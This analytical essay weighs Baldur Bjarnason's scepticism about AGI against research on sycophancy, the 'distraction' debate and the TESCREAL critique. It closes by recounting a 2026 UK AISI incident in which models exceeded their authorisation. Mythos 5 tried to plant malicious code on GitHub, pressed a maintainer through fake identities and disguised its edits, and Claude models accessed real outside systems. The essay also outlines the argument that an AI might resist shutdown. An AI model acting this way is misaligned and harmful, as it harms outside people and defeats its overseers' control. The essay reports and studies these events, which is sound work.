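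Bjarnason suggested in the 2023 essay that people who know how the trick works should find it easier to spot, but noticing flattery may not be enough to resist its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw the chatbot, but not how much it swayed their judgment of their own conduct in a conflict. This finding fits his later position better. In *Avoiding generative models is the rational and responsible thing to do*, he compared chatbots to pharmaceuticals, whose benefits and harms nobody can establish by trying them at home.

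All this is good evidence that chatbots can make people overconfident, but much weaker evidence about AGI. Batista and Griffiths measured confidence in a rule about numbers, and Chen and colleagues measured beliefs about the minds of existing LLMs. Neither group examined whether a more capable system was coming or would be dangerous.

### The wrongly cast horoscope

Even a complete explanation of why people believe in AGI would not show that the belief is false. Someone may fear flying because of a film and still be on a plane with a faulty engine. The LLMentalist essay offers only two explanations for the apparent intelligence of chatbots, which are that the industry has stumbled on a new kind of mind or that the illusion is entirely in the user's mind. But people could easily overrate a system that does reason to some extent. Bjarnason rules this out by claiming that nothing in an LLM could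 produce reasoning, so the essay depends on the case against AGI and cannot add much to it.

His story of the astrologer suggests a way to separate the two explanations. The client was happy with a horoscope that was wrong, which showed that its content had never mattered. The content of a chatbot's advice on a career or a marriage might not matter much either. But if a chatbot corrects a computer program wrongly, the program still fails its tests, however impressed the user is. In the machine-checked mathematics of 2026, a wrong proof likewise fails its check. A Forer statement works because it is true of nearly everyone, whereas a correction that fixes one program will usually be useless in another. Bjarnason's description of a chatbot's answers as "statistically generic" therefore doesn't fit such corrections well.

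The account of training is also out of date. When developers reward a model only for verifiably correct answers, a wrong answer to a sum earns no reward, however confident it sounds. This has not solved the older problem of models telling people what they want to hear, which GPT-5.1 still did in the number game. Together, the two kinds of training can produce a model that is good at mathematics but bad at disagreeing with its user.

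The illusion also can't explain where the fear came from. Goedecke points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most influential early writer on the danger, has been publishing papers arguing that superintelligent AI could destroy all human life since at least 2008, well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Bjarnason rightly notes that people already attributed minds to simple chatbots, which had existed since the 1960s, but Yudkowsky was writing about hypothetical systems that nobody could talk to. Goedecke himself finds the prospect of extinction "too silly to credit", but he thinks that people who have spelled out their reasons for two decades deserve to be taken as sincere.

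The illusion might still explain why so many more people became worried in 2023. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that when a model such as GPT-4 comes out, many people who had not been worried about AI play with it and become much more worried. He notes that this can make sense if they had not expected AI to improve so much so soon. Bjarnason would see the same people as marks who had talked themselves into it. Which of them is right depends on whether the worry came from long conversations with the chatbot or from what it could do.

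## Does he think AGI risk is a distraction, and whose side is he on?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others signed it (Goudarzi, 2023). The same day, Bjarnason complained on his website that "AGI nonsense" and other science fiction dominated the talk about AI, and that no one was asking if the products did what their makers promised. He did not name the statement, so the timing may be a coincidence.

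Most people who call AGI risk a distraction mean that it draws attention away from the people AI already harms, or from the companies responsible. According to Goudarzi, Bender made roughly this argument in reply to the statement. Bjarnason's narrower complaint was that people should be asking whether the product works.

Taken literally, his note was wrong, since he had published a book on that question a month earlier. Worry about advanced AI can also lead people to test the products. The 2023 paper that found GPT-4 giving inconsistent answers to reworded questions has "superhuman models" in its title because its method was meant for checking systems that know more than their examiners.

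In a second note, from 30 August 2023, Bjarnason explained that he was writing less about the practical risks of generative models because no realistic discussion was possible with people who think "AI is people and can be used to replace people". He attached an anonymous post in which the writer called GPT almost indistinguishable from sentient and smarter than 99% of human experts. That writer was an enthusiast, not someone afraid of extinction. Still, Bjarnason's note records one case of belief in machine minds reducing discussion of practical risks.

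By 2026 he was blaming something else. In his post on whether he had hardened against LLMs, Bjarnason lists what appalled him in his original research:

- deceptive design that plays on anthropomorphism and confirmation bias
- an "all-out assault on labour", and vendors who make it impossible for schools and universities to manage the technology
- child sexual abuse material in the training data and the output
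- software that is "insecure on every level"
- fabrications and mediocre work
- vendors who ignore the law, which may leave their customers liable

Elsewhere in the post he writes that the software's psychological manipulation has driven people to suicide, and that healthcare providers around the world are adopting Whisper, the transcription model he warns against. He gives no figures for either claim, and he never suggests that fear of AGI made people ignore these harms. In his telling, managers and programmers heard about the harms, said "oh, no", and carried on because they hoped to become 5–10% more productive. If he is right, less talk of AGI would not have helped much.

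### What happened when people read about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the more common version of the claim. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024, mostly in the United States. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

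The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have dropped. The table shows how those ratings changed. Its last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses.

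| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is clearly more than chance would explain. The distraction theory predicts the one drop, which narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. But the drop did not reappear in the third study, which was larger. People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

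*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, takes the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". This overstates the result, because people can rate both risks nine out of ten in a survey even when coverage of one leaves less room on a front page for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

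The experiments also provide little evidence about Bjarnason's own version of the distraction claim, because Hoes and Gilardi asked about harms and not about whether the products work. To test his version, someone would have to show managers extinction headlines and then count the questions they ask a vendor.

Another reason to doubt that talk of extinction distracts the public much from other issues is that it may not hold their attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for campaigning organisations, found that campaigns centred on extinction had not produced lasting public engagement. People became more concerned when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health.

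### Where the money went

The best argument that AGI risk is a distraction is about money, and Gebru makes it in a 2023 conversation that Truthdig published as *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. As she tells it, billionaires including Elon Musk and Peter Thiel funded DeepMind, which set out to build AGI. Google bought DeepMind, and people alarmed by this founded OpenAI to save humanity. Some of OpenAI's staff later decided it was not careful enough and left to found Anthropic, which received hundreds of millions of dollars from donors linked to effective altruism. Gebru says that ten years earlier she could avoid people who talked about an AI apocalypse. Now they were at the forefront of funding in her field, and she felt they were "actually preventing me from doing my job".

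On this account, fear of AGI not only drew attention away from harmful companies but also helped to create them. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic did give safety as a reason for starting the companies, so she has a point. But we can't tell from this history where the money would have gone otherwise, and Musk and Thiel might not have spent it on the working conditions of data labellers.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers a simpler explanation for the later boom: ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and the investment made people more worried about existential risk. But it accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from present harms. Bjarnason would probably agree, given how little he trusts those executives.

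The evidence on government policy consists mostly of warnings. In March 2024, organisations including the American Civil Liberties Union and Mozilla wrote to the US agency responsible for the new AI Safety Institute, asking it to make sure that emerging concerns did not overshadow well-known harms, according to Data & Society's *Ensuring AI safety begins with addressing algorithmic harms now* (2024). They also asked the institute to "continue" taking a broad view of safety, which suggests that it had not yet narrowed its view. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that in Britain a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. Neither warning shows that an agency dropped its work on, say, biased hiring software to study extinction.

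A 2023 *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday while AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connection between them. Caring about both seems right in principle, but a regulator with a small staff still has to decide what to work on first.

### Bender, Gebru and TESCREAL

Bjarnason takes much of his account of language models from the stochastic parrots paper, which Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru co-wrote. He once posted a link, without comment, to an article about Gebru's warnings of bias in AI. In 2026 he complained about the industry's response to his work and that of "others actively highlighting the risks". All this places him closer to Bender and Gebru than to the AI safety movement, though he has said almost nothing about that movement, which they have discussed at length.

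After the pause letter of March 2023 cited the parrots paper, Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In a passage quoted by Axbom (2023), they said they were not surprised to see such a letter from a longtermist organisation but were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it. According to *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, the harms are real and present and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems, so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

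Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, later attributed the interest in AGI to a group of movements they call TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements overlap in their members and donors. Their aims include enhancing human beings, settling space and building superhuman minds, and some give great weight to people who do not yet exist. In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace the ideals behind much of the pursuit of AGI to Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while their makers use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

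On this theory, people who expect AGI to bring paradise and people who expect it to kill everyone belong to the same camp. Torres explains how this reasoning can make present suffering look small. One estimate puts the number of possible future people at 10⁵⁸, which makes the 1.3 billion people now living in multidimensional poverty seem insignificant. Gebru calls the result a secular religion that suits billionaires, because it makes saving humanity their duty and excuses them from worrying about racial discrimination in their factories.

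The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, agrees that the label picks out assumptions shared by people who otherwise disagree, but objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become a posthuman. The worry also doesn't depend on vast numbers of future people, since those who have it generally expect advanced AI well before 2100. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Whether someone worries more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they believe AI might kill us all within 30 years.

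This reply is a good answer to the charge that AI safety rests on a strange moral philosophy. Tracing an idea back to eugenicists also doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. But the reply is a much weaker answer to Gebru's complaint about power, because a company can sincerely fear AGI and still underpay the people who label its data.

No known text by Bjarnason endorses the TESCREAL thesis. Like Gebru, he has called AGI a religion, but he was describing how believers talk and did not trace their ideas to eugenics or particular donors.

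Bjarnason's emphasis also differs from Gebru's because of who he usually writes for. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru talks about the Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's output, one of whom said he had lost his family because of five months of that work. Bjarnason also lists an assault on labour among his objections, but he wrote his book from the perspective of management and software design, and in it he called ChatGPT "the opposite of good software". If a vendor fixed the fabrications and security holes and kept the price low, most of his business case would disappear, but Gebru's objections about stolen data, exploited workers and concentrated power would still apply.

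### A goal without a mind

Bjarnason says very little about alignment research, even when his own complaints are relevant to it. For example, a chatbot that invents a source when the user asked for a real one has failed to do what the user intended. He treats this as a quality problem and doesn't ask whether the same kind of failure might become more dangerous in a more capable system.

AI safety researchers do ask, and Brennan summarizes their argument. Developers may build an extraordinarily powerful AI before they know how to make it do what they want. They can turn off and fix an ordinary program that malfunctions, but a misaligned AI wouldn't want to be turned off or fixed, and it might drive humanity extinct to stop them.

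The argument works without the word "want", which invites Bjarnason's reply that software doesn't want anything. A chess program protects its queen because positions without one usually lead to defeat, and it needs no feelings about the queen to do so. Likewise, a system that is good at finding ways to complete a task may resist being switched off because it couldn't complete the task afterwards. For this to become a catastrophe, the system must be capable enough to act effectively in the world, its goal must differ from what people want, and they must be unable to stop it in time. None of these conditions requires consciousness, feelings or a humanlike mind.

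*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) goes further and argues that AI could threaten humanity without being AGI, human-level or superintelligent. So even a proof that LLMs will never lead to AGI would not rule out the threat. Bjarnason's arguments about bumblebees' bodies and readers' imaginations do not address any of the three conditions. His argument that LLMs are fragile does address the first, because a system that fails whenever circumstances change will have trouble outwitting people.

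### The fake accounts on GitHub

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a small-scale example of goal-seeking gone wrong. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, asking them to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 runs, the models took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs by Anthropic's Mythos 5, a count also given in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other was by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

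In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although strangers did have to deal with the attempt.

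Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases that went further, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

AISI's own mistakes contributed to the July incident. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise seem impossible to solve within the model's limits, and nobody had told the model to leave real people alone. But in other runs it had the instructions it needed and still didn't follow them. In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concluded that alignment failures had also contributed.

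The model may also have thought that the maintainers were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by recreating the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. That conclusion was true in the recreations, which makes its behaviour there harder to judge. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies.

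People set up the exercise, opened the internet connection and wrote the faulty prompt, as Gebru and her colleagues could point out. But no one told the model to deceive anybody, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. In their TESCREAL paper, Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks with safety protocols instead of trying to build an all-knowing system. Finding one piece of data in a simulated network is a very well-defined task, but AISI gave it to general-purpose models, so the incident also supports Gebru and Torres's worry about such systems.

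Bjarnason could recognise several items from his own list. The models tried to plant malicious code and manipulate people, and Mythos 5 did so in nine runs of the exercise but not in the other 34, which is the kind of unpredictability he complains about. An AI safety researcher would add that the model was pursuing a goal capably enough to look for ways to get past people. People can see the danger without deciding whether the model has a mind, because the code would have run either way if the maintainer had approved it.

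Bjarnason and the safety researchers take fairly similar positions on practical matters. He tells buyers not to rely on vendors' statements, while UK AISI tests the vendors' models itself and planned to have METR, an independent evaluation group, review AISI's own incident. AISI also advises organisations to get the basics of security right and be cautious with outside code, which is the kind of advice Bjarnason gives. But he usually recommends keeping LLMs away from important work, or not using them at all. That may protect a company from its own chatbot, but it would not have protected the maintainer, whom the model targeted during someone else's test.
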